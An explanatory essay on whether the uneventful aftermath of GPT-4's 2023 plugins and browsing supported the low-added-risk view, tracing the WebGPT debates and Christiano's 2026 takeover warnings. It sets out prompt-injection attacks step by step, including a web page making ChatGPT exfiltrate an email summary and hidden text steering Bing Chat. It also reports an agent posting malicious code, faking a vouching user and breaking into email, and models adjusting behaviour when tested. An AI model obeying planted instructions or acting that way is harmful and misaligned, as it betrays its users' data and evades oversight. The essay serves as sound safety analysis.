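# Did the uneventful aftermath of GPT-4 tool access vindicate the low-added-risk view?

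## What was GPT-4 connected to in 2023?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Nine days later, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would gain a web browser, a tool for running code, and connections to outside services such as Expedia and Instacart. Letting a language model use outside software is called tool access. Some researchers held that it added little risk, and others objected. Nobody has reported any serious harm from it, and people still disagree about what that proves.

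GPT-4 was already connected to the internet before the announcement. Members of the public had been using an early version of it with a search engine since early February, through the preview of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. Microsoft confirmed this on the day of GPT-4's release, GeekWire reported. The March launch went further by letting the model run programs and send requests to other companies' systems.

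### How a plugin worked

On its own, a language model only produces text. That text can contain instructions, but some other process has to carry them out. OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), starts from this limitation. Plugins, available in ChatGPT from March 2023 to spring 2024, supplied that process by letting the model call outside services.

Many companies run an API (application programming interface), a set of web addresses where their computers accept requests from other programs. To turn an API into a plugin, a company wrote two files. The first, the manifest, was short and contained the plugin's name, one description for people, another for the model, and a link to the second file. OpenAI's sample manifest, for a to-do list, is twelve lines long. The second file, the API specification, listed the addresses, what each one did, and what data it expected. *How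 ChatGPT Plugins (could) work* (Cardoso, 2023), published four days after the launch, explained that the specification becomes a prompt, or written instructions for the model on how to use the service.

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, downloaded the files of the travel site KAYAK and traced the path of a request. For a user looking for a flight, it went like this:

1. The user enables the KAYAK plugin. ChatGPT's software copies the plugin's description and its list of addresses into the model's context, the text that the model processes before it writes a reply.
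2. The user asks for a flight on a certain date.
3. Given the description in its context, the model produces a request for KAYAK's flight-search address and fills in the details, such as the departure city.
4. OpenAI's system sends the request to KAYAK, whose own servers run the search and return the results.
5. The results enter the context, and the model turns them into an answer in ordinary prose.

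Users did not see the text from step 1. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the developer forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, the description goes into a message "invisible to end users", and the model "may choose to invoke" the service if it seems relevant. No fixed rule determined when the model called a service; that depended on how it processed a few sentences of English. Iqbal and colleagues point out that the model could interpret those sentences too broadly or too narrowly.

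The design also let text from third parties into the model's context twice, first in the plugin's description and again in the returned result. This exposed the model to prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in a web page, email or file and the model follows them as if its user had written them. A browser has the same weakness because other people write the pages it fetches.

### The launch and its restrictions

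Twelve companies built the first plugins: Expedia, FiscalNote, Instacart, KAYAK, Klarna, Milo, OpenTable, Shopify, Slack, Speak, Wolfram and Zapier. Most offered one kind of service, such as restaurant bookings or mathematical computation. Zapier's was broader because Zapier links other applications together. Its plugin connected ChatGPT to Gmail, Google Sheets and Trello, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins are publishers' worst nightmare*.

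OpenAI ran two plugins itself. The browser searched the web through Microsoft's Bing and cited the pages it used. The code interpreter ran Python programs and could work on files the user uploaded. OpenAI also published the code for a retrieval plugin, which organizations could use to let ChatGPT search their own documents.

Access began with a waitlist, and OpenAI gave priority to a small number of developers and subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called plugins "very experimental still". The launch came with these restrictions:

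| Applied to | Restriction | What it was for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Browser | GET requests only, which fetch pages but submit no forms | To exclude transactions, which leave more room for security and safety problems |
| Browser | Operation in an isolated service | To keep browsing apart from the rest of OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Browser | Rate limits, and obedience to websites' instructions not to crawl them | To spare websites excessive traffic and respect publishers' wishes |
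| Code interpreter | A sandbox (a computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching anything outside it) with no internet access | To stop code written by the model from having unintended effects in the real world |
| Third-party plugins | A confirmation step, which the plugin's developer had to build, for requests that might alter a user's data | To let the user approve a change before it happened |
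| All plugins | Waitlist and staged rollout | To study real use before widening access |

OpenAI did not present these measures as complete protection. It wrote that the GET limit "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain risks. For example, a GET request can still send information out, because the address it requests may contain text. Some of the measures, such as the rate limits that protected websites from too many visits, had little to do with dangerous behavior by a model.

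The tightest limits also covered only OpenAI's own two tools. Third-party plugins could use POST requests, which send data to a service and can change something there. KAYAK's flight search used a POST request, though a harmless one. The 2023 browser could read the web but not fill in forms on it, a limit that never applied to the plugin system as a whole. OpenAI reasoned that outside action should go through services built for the purpose, and it described third-party plugins as a "safety-first method" of connecting its models to the world.

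How well that worked depended on the rules for plugin developers and on whether OpenAI enforced them. Besides the confirmation step, OpenAI required encrypted connections, and a login for any plugin that acted on a user's behalf. It restricted each plugin's communication to its own web domain and said it would remove plugins that changed after review. Iqbal and colleagues judged these rules a step in the right direction but insufficient. They also cited anecdotal evidence, and the experience of some developers, that OpenAI did not fully enforce the rules.

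### What the red teams had found

Before the launch, OpenAI had internal and external red teams attack plugins to find their weaknesses. They found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, get around safety restrictions, and misuse information that users sent to them. OpenAI said these findings had shaped its safeguards and its decision to go slowly. The announcement included no success rates for the attacks and no results for the same attacks with the safeguards in place. TechCrunch commented that time would tell whether the safeguards were enough.

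OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had described a more concrete example earlier that month. A red teamer connected an early version of GPT-4 to a web search, a search of the chemical literature, a molecule database, a synthesis planner, and a tool for checking whether a compound was for sale. The task was to find compounds with properties similar to those of the leukemia drug dasatinib and buy one. The system found alternatives that were for sale. When the red teamer tried to order one, the supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the red teamer's home for reasons OpenAI could not establish.

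Dasatinib is a medicine and nobody was harmed, but OpenAI wrote that the same procedure could find substitutes for dangerous compounds. The company therefore knew by March 2023 that tools let GPT-4 do things it could not do by producing text alone. It is harder to tell from the example how much danger this created, because an expert red teamer had chosen and combined the tools.

### From alpha to closure

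The dates up to November 2023 in this table come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The two closing dates come from a notice on the developer forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. Zapier gave its customers the same dates.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 23 March 2023 | Plugins open to the first users and developers on the waitlist |
| 12 May 2023 | Browsing and third-party plugins start to reach all Plus subscribers as a beta |
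| 3 July 2023 | OpenAI switches browsing off |
| 6 July 2023 | The code interpreter starts to reach all Plus subscribers |
| 27 September 2023 | Browsing returns |
| 17 October 2023 | Browsing leaves beta |
| 6 November 2023 | OpenAI introduces GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that users can build |
| 19 March 2024 | Users can no longer start conversations with plugins |
| 9 April 2024 | Existing plugin conversations end |

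The catalog had more than 70 third-party plugins at the start of the May beta, according to The Independent. Iqbal and colleagues collected 268 on 6 June, and by the end there were a little over 1,000.

OpenAI withdrew the browser in July, saying in a statement reproduced by Digital Trends that it wanted to "do right by content owners". Users could sometimes get a web page's full text by asking for it, and Lazzaro (2023), in *ChatGPT plugs into the internet’s real-time data firehose—again*, reported that this bypassed paywalls and privacy settings. The episode shows that OpenAI could and did pull a tool within weeks of a problem, though the problem was very different from the harms that worried safety researchers.

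The closure in 2024 was no retreat from tool access either. OpenAI explained it by the popularity of GPTs, and the plugin mechanism lived on inside them under the name "Actions", with a similar structure. By September 2026 the company was rolling out always-on agents with their own cloud computers. (The old name has also come back: what OpenAI calls a plugin in its current developer guidelines is a newer product.)

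The model behind the tools was not always GPT-4, or at least not always under that name. Windows Central's *The latest ChatGPT feature rolling out brings it closer to Bing Chat* reported that early users of the browser in April 2023 saw it listed as "GPT-3.5 with browsing". A separate GPT-4 version came later, according to Landian News' *OpenAI Debuts Web Browsing (GPT-4) Alpha Mode, Expanding ChatGPT's Online Query Capabilities*. O'Reilly's *ChatGPT, Now with Plugins* confirms that third-party plugins did run on GPT-4 when they opened to Plus subscribers. Some of the uneventful early months of browsing may therefore be evidence about a weaker model.

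### Added risk, and what counts as harm

A model with tools may be dangerous for reasons that have nothing to do with the tools. The dispute is about added risk: the difference between the risk with a given kind of access and the risk without it, all else equal. For serious harm over some fixed period, it can take the form

added risk = P(serious harm, with access) − P(serious harm, without access).

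Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of serious harm in a year was 1 in 10,000 without plugins and 3 in 10,000 with them. Plugins would have tripled the risk but added only 2 in 10,000, so a year without serious harm would have been almost certain either way.

OpenAI's testers made a similar comparison when they studied whether GPT-4 could help people seeking nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that research took less time with GPT-4, sometimes by several hours, and was no less accurate. Much of the information was available without the model, so the difference between the two is the useful figure. That difference was measured in hours of research, though, and OpenAI noted that the testers were not estimating how likely anyone was to use the model for this purpose. The right baseline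 for plugins is also less obvious, because developers could already call GPT-4 from their own software through OpenAI's paid API.

Three grades of evidence about harm are also easily confused. A demonstrated flaw is a weakness that someone has shown to exist, even if it hurt nobody, such as those OpenAI's red teams exposed through prompt injection. A limited realized harm is an actual loss to a limited number of people. ChatGPT showing paywalled articles to non-subscribers is a mild case. Serious harm is large-scale damage or loss of control over a model. Iqbal and colleagues, for instance, found many plugins with the potential for attacks, but they stress that the causes may have been bugs or poor security practice rather than malice. There could be many such findings without any serious harm having occurred.

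The low-added-risk view is the claim that giving the models of 2021 to 2023 web and tool access raised the risk of serious harm very little. Some researchers committed to it before anyone knew how the launches would turn out, and the question is whether the absence of serious harm since then shows that they were right. The capability reply is that GPT-4 was too weak for a harmless outcome to be much evidence about tool access in general. If a model could not have done serious damage even with a browser and a code interpreter, it is no surprise that it did none. The precedent reply is that the real harm of the 2023 launches was to make tool access routine before stronger models arrived. If so, the harm would not show up as an accident involving GPT-4, and a year or two without incident could even have made it worse by persuading developers and the public that such connections were safe.

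## What did each side predict before the outcome was known?

The argument about tool access began with GPT-3, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-4. In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser, calling the system WebGPT, and published their reasons for thinking it was safe to give it access to the live web. A few researchers disputed this in 2022, and a larger group of critics joined them when plugins arrived in March 2023. They made claims about different models and expected trouble at different times, so a quiet outcome bears on some claims much more than on others.

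### WebGPT and its "very low" risk

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues built a text-only web browser for a language model. At each step, the model received a written summary that included the question, part of the current web page and the number of actions left. It had to reply with one of ten commands, such as searching Bing, clicking a link, scrolling or quoting a passage, and any other output had no effect. The model had no memory of earlier steps beyond what was in the summary. In the main tests, it could take at most 100 actions before answering.

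WebGPT had to support its answers with references, and human raters judged whether those references were trustworthy. The team could see that a model able to fill in forms might edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit. If the model happened to do this during reinforcement learning, a training method that makes rewarded behavior more frequent, the reward would probably reinforce it.

Nakano and colleagues judged the risk of WebGPT exploiting real-world side effects to be "very low". The browser only let the model query Bing and follow existing links, so it had no direct way to edit anything. The team accepted that a capable enough system could gain privileges nobody had given it, citing Max Harms's science fiction novel *Crystal Society*, but WebGPT seemed to them far too weak to do this.

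The limit on the browser was weaker than it sounds. Following a link sends a GET request, which under web standards should change nothing on the site, but on many sites it does. A commenter on the forum LessWrong mentioned cases where browsers fetched links automatically, which logged users out, deleted files or banned people. Much of the case for low risk therefore depended on the model being weak, which was easy to believe of GPT-3. The team had to collect about 6,000 human demonstrations, partly because GPT-3 did not know the format of the browser's commands.

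The "very low" estimate applied only to WebGPT. It does not automatically extend to GPT-4 with plugins, a much stronger model that could do more than search and follow links. Nakano and colleagues wrote that the burden of proof for giving models web access should rise with their capabilities, "even at train time". They suggested tripwire tests, which give a model a chance to misbehave and raise an alarm if it does.

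### Hilton's case against tight restrictions

Safety researchers had long discussed "boxing" an AI system, which means cutting it off from the outside world so that it can only exchange text with the people who run it. Jacob Hilton, one of WebGPT's project leads, soon addressed the broader worry that work like WebGPT might let AI out of the box by encouraging research on models that act on the web. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022), he called this concern worth taking seriously but thought the case for it was weak.

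Hilton mainly argued that the more capable a model is, the less access it needs to do damage. Mild restrictions, such as a ban on filling in forms, would therefore matter less as models improved. He thought only heavy restrictions would meaningfully improve safety, and that it was hard to justify how much they would hinder research.

Hilton also thought that early use of weak models would reveal risks "while the stakes are still low" and that their failures would give organizations practice in evaluating such risks. OpenAI gave a similar reason for the staged rollout of plugins in 2023. Hilton wanted researchers to assess the danger conservatively before each project and to monitor the model during it.

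Hilton had already considered an early form of the precedent reply. It held that if AI could for some period do serious damage but not escape from a sandbox, boxing would work during that period and a habit of giving models access would be dangerous. He did not find this persuasive, though he asked whether anyone had a better version. He did say that people should think carefully before crossing one "bright line", which was training models on tasks that require side effects in the real world. A plugin that orders groceries has such side effects, but Hilton was writing about training, not use.

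The case for early use depends on gradual progress. Hilton thought his research direction had an advantage if transformative AI was around 10 to 40 years away and arrived through a "slow takeoff", without a sudden jump in capabilities. In the comments he explained that catching misalignment (a model pursuing something its developers did not intend) early is less valuable if there is such a jump. A lesson from a weak model helps only if there is time to apply it and the stronger model fails in a similar way.

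### The exchange between Christiano and Habryka

Later in 2022 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, argued publicly about WebGPT. Christiano had a stake in the project, which Nakano and colleagues thank him and Beth Barnes for suggesting. He wrote that he had also talked to the team early on and thought even then that the case for serious risk was very weak.

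Habryka called WebGPT one of the most harmful projects, in expectation, that OpenAI had worked on. He described it as approximately "reinforcement learning on the internet", with very minimal safeguards. Yet he did not think connecting GPT-3 to the internet was "risky at current capability levels". He objected to the direction of the work, because he expected most of WebGPT's effect to come from other people pursuing the same approach, and he thought training models to act on the web was among the worst paths the field could take.

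Christiano's description fits the path he feared better than it fits WebGPT. WebGPT's three main models learned by imitating human demonstrations, then produced several answers, from which a second model picked the best. The team also trained some versions with reinforcement learning, but this added little to the main method, and the reward depended on predicted human ratings of the answers. As Christiano also pointed out, nobody was rewarding WebGPT for long-term consequences on the internet.

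Habryka then drew the opposite conclusion from Hilton's main argument: if a capable model can do great harm with very little access, developers should restrict access heavily and accept the drawbacks. He also thought that even partial limits help, because they make it harder for a model to build a good picture of the outside world and learn how to manipulate people. He agreed that it was reasonable to look for risky behavior early. But he wanted strong safeguards and a clear message that such research should stop quite soon, and he thought the WebGPT work lacked that message.

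Christiano answered that developers can do useful work with either a smarter model that has little access or a less intelligent model that has more. He preferred the less intelligent model, because he thought the great majority of catastrophic risk came from making models smarter. He worried most about models that optimize in ways people do not understand, or that only pretend to share their developers' aims. He thought cutting off the web would add only "a tiny bit of safety" while making models significantly less useful, and that developers might then compensate by making them smarter. He also thought that a model smart enough to be dangerous with internet access would very likely be dangerous without it. A lab that relied on isolating its models could end up with one that would be catastrophic if it got out.

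The disagreement is easier to see with two thresholds:

- *a* is the capability at which a model with web access could do serious harm.
- *b* is the capability at which a model without web access could do serious harm.

Suppose a model needs capability *a* to cause serious harm with web access, and capability *b* to cause it without. Access can only widen what a model is able to do, so *a* ≤ *b*. Below *a*, access adds almost no risk of serious harm because the model cannot make use of it. Access adds the most risk between *a* and *b*, where the model can cause serious harm only with access. Above *b*, access adds less risk because the model could cause the harm without it.

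Christiano thought the gap was small. Habryka thought it mattered a great deal, because he believed the leading labs hoped to get safety research out of models that were not fully trustworthy but could not yet break out. Christiano and Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, both said he was overstating how much the labs relied on this. All the same, Habryka and Christiano agreed in placing GPT-3 below *a*. (The thresholds are a simplification. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that intelligence is not a single quantity, and that boxing is largely a way to control what a model knows.)

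Christiano and Habryka came closest to a measurable disagreement over WebGPT's share of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Christiano said he would think very differently if that share were more than 0.1%. Habryka found it strange to put it so low. He estimated that WebGPT was taking up about 4–5% of OpenAI's research staff, and 1% seemed to him a more reasonable baseline. They were partly measuring different things, because Christiano replied that he meant direct risk, which he thought came overwhelmingly from training smarter models and from deploying public systems that people might use in unexpected ways. If they counted indirect effects, such as helping OpenAI raise money, his estimate would move back toward WebGPT's share of the company's activities.

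Events could hardly have settled the matter. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's activities carried a 10% chance of catastrophe. If WebGPT accounted for at most 0.1% of that risk, as Christiano estimated, its chance of causing a catastrophe would be at most 1 in 10,000. Habryka's estimate of 1% would make it 1 in 1,000. Both estimates would therefore put the chance of no catastrophe from WebGPT at 99.9% or higher.

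Christiano conceded that WebGPT might draw more interest to the area because it was a cool thing to do with AI, which he called the best argument against it. He could imagine this making its publication harmful on balance, though that was not his view. There was also some evidence that WebGPT was less novel than Habryka supposed. Another participant noted that Facebook's AI researchers had published a language model with search engine access six months earlier. That system was more limited, since it wrote a search query and received documents but could not click through pages as WebGPT could.

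Christiano also expected low-stakes failures to be useful. He argued that if a successor to WebGPT found ways to earn its reward by cheating, the example would teach people a lot and do almost no direct harm. Habryka worried that the field would have adopted the method by then, which is why the two could agree about GPT-3 and still disagree about the project.

### The critics of spring 2023

With the arrival of plugins, the critics had GPT-4 and a commercial product to write about, but most of them were still looking ahead.

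A contributor to LessWrong wrote one of the gloomiest early reactions. It allowed for the possibility that GPT-4 was "not yet capable of destroying civilization". The contributor's fear was that businesses would build models into everything, until any outage became economically unacceptable and there was no way back. Then "the next few iterations" of the model, combined with the right plugins, might produce an agent capable of catastrophe. (An agent is a model that runs in a loop and takes many steps toward a goal with little human input.)

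Another LessWrong user did object to GPT-4 as it stood, arguing that it still made things up and so could do damage through incompetence even if it never became more capable or more malicious. The user's most specific concerns were about private data and money. The user called the whole arrangement "insanely risky" but gave no probability and did not indicate how large the damage might be.

In *AI Safety Newsletter #1*, the Center for AI Safety distinguished short-term dangers from long-term ones. In the short term, it argued, GPT-4 already had some dangerous knowledge, users knew prompts that got around its refusals, and plugins could let it act without a person in between. The center also said that other developers could connect models with weaker safeguards to the same infrastructure, such as GPT-4chan, which its creator had trained on posts from the forum 4chan.

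Looking to the longer term, the center called plugins "a risky precedent for future systems" because they ran directly against the idea of boxing. It also thought plugins had put pressure on competitors. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic gave its own model access to Zapier, and through it to more than 5,000 apps. The center thus made nearly all of the precedent reply before anyone knew how the plugin launch would turn out.

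Some readers wondered whether the safety community had waited too long to call for boxing, which means isolating an AI from the outside world. One of them commented on *GPT-4 Plugs In*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued in the early 2000s that a box would not hold a dangerous AI. According to the commenter, optimists had concluded from this by the 2020s that boxing was not worth the trouble, and it was strange to complain about the lack of a safeguard that nobody had demanded. "Nobody" is too strong, since Habryka had said in 2022 that he hoped OpenAI would box its systems. But the comment helps explain why critics had no agreed forecast of what would happen if developers did not box their systems.

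Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, worried about a more ordinary kind of failure. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted that April, Leike asked people to pause before they "scramble to deeply integrate LLMs [large language models] everywhere in the economy". He called the technology immature and warned of "a lot of correlated failures". Correlated failures tend to happen together, as when thousands of companies build on the same model and one fault in it can affect them all. The Center for AI Safety dated Leike's tweet to a week before the plugins announcement, so he was not reacting to plugins. His warning applies to them only as one case of hasty integration, and the damage he described requires a degree of dependence on LLMs that hardly existed in early 2023.

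The critics with the most hands-on experience were GPT-4's own testers. For *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the roughly 50 experts OpenAI had hired to probe the model before release. They shared a concern about connecting language models to outside sources through plugins. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia, called GPT-4 a frozen system with no memory and asked what would happen if it had internet access. Dan Hendrycks said plugins risked a world in which humans were "out of the loop". He asked what would happen if a chatbot could post someone's private information, get into their bank account or send the police to their house. Hendrycks also directed the Center for AI Safety, so his comments and the center's newsletter are not independent warnings. OpenAI responded that it had tested plugins before launch and would keep updating GPT-4.

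Only Andrew White, a chemical engineer, described a grave danger that he thought already existed. He had used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent. With tools that supplied scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, the model then found a place to make it. White saw a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry" and added, "Right now, that exists." But as in the dasatinib test, an expert was working with specialized tools, and OpenAI used the testers' findings to retrain the model before its release. The danger he demonstrated was therefore greater than what ordinary subscribers could create with the model, unless they found a way around its refusals.

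Heather Frase, who had tested whether GPT-4 could help with crimes, expected risks to grow as more people used the technology. She called for a public ledger of incidents, like those for cybersecurity and consumer fraud. Without one, it is hard to know how much weight to give an absence of reported harm.

### What would have proved each of them wrong

Some of these claims were much easier to prove wrong than others. The table gives an outcome that would have counted against each claim.

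| Who and when | Prediction | Models covered | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nakano and colleagues, 2021 | Very low risk from real-world side effects | WebGPT | WebGPT altering websites, or finding a way around its ten commands |
| Hilton, 2022 | Early use reveals problems cheaply | Weak models, given gradual progress | A disaster with a weak model, or a jump in ability that makes the early lessons useless |
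| Christiano, 2022 | Web access adds little, and smarter models are the main danger | WebGPT directly, later models by extension | Serious harm that a model could not have done without the web |
| Habryka, 2022 | WebGPT pushes the field toward dangerous training methods | Mainly later models | Other developers ignoring the approach, or powerful web agents proving easy to control |
| Leike, 2023 | Hasty integration leads to correlated failures | Language models across the economy | Deep and widespread dependence without such failures |
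| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | More vulnerability now and a bad precedent later | GPT-4 and its successors | No new means of attack through plugins, and tighter limits on later models |
| White, 2023 | Significant risk of dangerous chemistry | GPT-4 with suitable tools | Tests in which the tools give would-be poisoners no real help |
| LessWrong contributor, 2023 | Perhaps a catastrophe-capable agent within a few versions | GPT-4's successors | Several stronger versions with tools, none of them capable of catastrophe |

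Hendrycks and Hernández-Orallo are missing because they mostly asked questions. A question can point to a real danger, but no outcome can refute it.

The table contains almost no predictions of serious harm from GPT-4 itself. White came closest, but he spoke of a risk without saying how likely it was. The Center for AI Safety's short-term warning was about vulnerabilities, which can increase without anyone exploiting them on a large scale. Habryka, the most persistent critic of WebGPT, had explicitly said that the current model was not the problem. Most of these critics would have expected an uneventful year or two with GPT-4, or at least should not have been surprised by it.

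The supporters had not made a firm prediction about GPT-4 either. Hilton and Christiano were writing about WebGPT, a GPT-3 system that could search and follow links. Christiano's argument does extend to plugins, because he thought keeping AI off the internet made relatively little sense as a safety measure in general. But his 0.1% threshold applied to WebGPT's direct risk, and nobody in the exchange estimated the risk of a stronger model that could send email or place orders. In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz asked a narrower question, whether plugins added much risk beyond what API access already allowed.

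Christiano's position would have been seriously weakened if GPT-4 had used a plugin to do large-scale damage that it could not have done otherwise. He was taking only a small risk, however, because his opponent did not expect that outcome from the models of the time either.

### Does Christiano's 2026 warning fit?

In November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in the opening Hinton Lecture in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that he put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

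A week later, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, by which he meant AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year unless developers slowed down.

This is mostly consistent with his earlier dismissal of the dangers of connecting AI to the internet. In 2022 he had written that the danger came from making models smarter, and by 2026 they were far smarter. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he cited hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. He proposed to address the same cause by having developers stop improving their training algorithms for now, because their security was too weak to prevent theft. His fear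 in 2026 that labs would build dangerous systems, hold them back for safety reasons and then lose them to thieves resembled his 2022 warning that boxing such a system would leave a lab one leak away from catastrophe. He also told Patel that a system trained entirely inside a data center could still end up beyond human control, which applies the old claim that *a* and *b* lie close together to superintelligence.

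Some of what Christiano said in 2026 suggests that, for models between GPT-4 and superintelligence, access may matter more than his 2022 comments implied. One of his examples was a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute had evaluated earlier that year. According to Field, the agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub, invented a second user to vouch for the code and broke into a maintainer's email. An agent without outside access could have done none of this directly. In a lecture covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano also described how an AI system working against a government could "recruit human allies", which would require some channel to people. These examples do not count against the low-added-risk view, which covers only the models of 2021 to 2023.

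The benefits Christiano expected from early failures also look less certain. Gibbs quotes him as saying that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested" and that they already adjust their behavior to suit the evaluator. If so, failures that do little harm are harder to observe, and good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. Patel adds that Christiano gives no single current approach better than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control. Early experience with weak models may still have helped, since nobody knows how things would stand without it, but by Christiano's account it had not solved the problem.

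Hilton's case for learning from weak models was strongest if transformative AI was at least ten years away, which from 2022 meant 2032 or later. If Christiano's one-in-three chance is anywhere near right, there may be much less time than that to use the lessons. A shorter timetable also gives more weight to Christiano's concession to Habryka that projects like WebGPT might speed up the field by making it more exciting. In 2022 he thought this possible harm probably did not outweigh the benefits. By 2026 the speed of progress was one of the things that alarmed him most.

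## What went wrong in 2023 and 2024?

Many things went wrong with ChatGPT's tools between March 2023 and the end of 2024, but nearly all of them were very minor. Researchers demonstrated many flaws, but the documented losses were few and small. The clearest losses were to publishers whose paywalled articles the browser displayed. No serious harm from tool access is on record for the period. It is fair to call the aftermath "uneventful" only if that means there was no large-scale damage or loss of control.

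| Event | When | Involved tool access? | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A software bug exposes chat titles and payment details | 20 March 2023 | No | Limited harm |
| Hidden text on web pages steers Bing Chat | 2023 | Yes | Demonstrated flaw |
| A web page gets ChatGPT to send out a user's email | May 2023 | Yes | Demonstrated flaw |
| ChatGPT's browser displays paywalled articles | Until 3 July 2023 | Yes | Limited harm |
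| Academics find risky behavior in dozens of plugins | June and July 2023 | Yes | Demonstrated flaw |
| Faulty logins leave plugin users open to account takeover | Found June 2023, published March 2024 | Yes | Demonstrated flaw |
| State-linked hackers use OpenAI's models | Published February 2024 | Not shown | Limited harm at most |
| Hidden text manipulates ChatGPT Search | December 2024 | Yes | Demonstrated flaw, possibly limited harm |

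### How a web page could steal an email

In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed what prompt injection could do once ChatGPT had plugins. The demonstration combined two of them. WebPilot fetched web pages, and Zapier's plugin could read a user's Gmail if the user had given it permission. In Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on Rehberger's blog, the attack goes like this:

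1. An attacker writes instructions into a web page. Anyone who controls some of the text on the page can do this, not just its owner.
2. The user asks ChatGPT to read the page. WebPilot returns the text, including the instructions.
3. The model follows the instructions. It calls the Zapier plugin, finds the latest email and summarizes it in 20 words.
4. It converts the summary into a form that fits in a web address and adds it to the end of an address on the attacker's server.
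5. It has WebPilot load that address, and the request itself delivers the summary to the attacker.

The planted text also included instructions for ChatGPT to print almost nothing and to go ahead without the user's approval, supposedly for the sake of "a great experience". It was a few sentences of English and contained no malicious code.

Security researchers have long called a program in ChatGPT's position a "confused deputy". Such a program has legitimate authority, and an outsider tricks it into using that authority. The user had allowed ChatGPT to read email, and the outsider exploited that permission through a web page.

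The confirmation step that OpenAI required of third-party plugins did not cover this case, because reading an email and loading a web page don't change anything. Zapier quickly added its own confirmation step, which users had to complete while logged in. Rehberger pointed out that a confirmation link inside the chat would not have been enough, because the planted text could have included an instruction for ChatGPT to click that too.

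Willison (2023) called it the first working demonstration he had seen of an attack on ChatGPT plugins that stole private data. The underlying trick was easy to repeat. A Tom's Hardware journalist copied an article and added an instruction at the end to search for flights from Seattle to Hawaii (*ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*). ChatGPT summarized the article correctly, then searched for the flights without asking.

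The flaw was real, and other people could reproduce at least part of the attack. But Rehberger presented the email theft as a proof of concept, and no real victim is publicly known. The attack also required the user to have a plugin that could read web pages and a plugin with access to private data enabled at the same time.

Other plugins remained vulnerable after Zapier's repair. Rehberger later counted 445 approved plugins, of which 51 used OAuth, a standard way to let one service act on a user's account at another without sharing the password. Those 51 were the most likely to handle personal data. In Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger reported trying a few plugins and finding more that a web page could hijack, in some cases to run code on remote machines or steal secrets. That sample is too small to show how common the weakness was. One of the plugins, Chat with Code,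 let a malicious page create repositories (project folders) in the user's GitHub account. OpenAI removed it from the store, as Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* records, but Rehberger considered the problem systemic and wanted a defense in ChatGPT itself.

### The same weakness in Bing Chat

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues had already described this kind of attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They named it indirect prompt injection because the attacker never prompts the model directly, but leaves text where the model will find it.

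The researchers tested Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and applications they had built on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model. They did not have access to ChatGPT's plugins. Bing Chat could read whatever page was open in Microsoft's Edge browser, so they hid instructions in web pages on their own computers, in comments that visitors would not see. This let them test a real product without planting anything on the public web.

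Bing Chat followed the hidden instructions in many of the tests. In one, a tester posed as a journalist and asked about the weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the tester's work and whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had a name, it offered a link containing a code based on it, which would have passed the name to an attacker. The hidden text had told the chatbot to be persuasive without arousing suspicion but had not suggested any of these tactics. In other tests, Bing Chat promised a free Amazon gift card to users who "verified" their accounts and denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.

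Microsoft's filter ended a conversation when a user typed a known trick for getting around the chatbot's rules, but it missed the same kind of text when the chatbot read it on a web page.

Greshake and colleagues built applications with more capabilities than Bing Chat, but these capabilities were simulated. The model could read and send email, look up contacts and store notes, using services that returned prepared content and could not reach any real system. One malicious email led the model to forward it to the user's contacts, where it could take over other models that read it, spreading as a computer worm does. Another attack saved part of its instructions in the model's notes, so that it came back in a later conversation.

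It is hard to say how dangerous any of this was in practice. Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates. They wrote that their instructions often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes, which suggests that an attacker would not have needed much skill. But some of the lies were too blatant to fool many people, and attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, lost much of their effect in larger projects.

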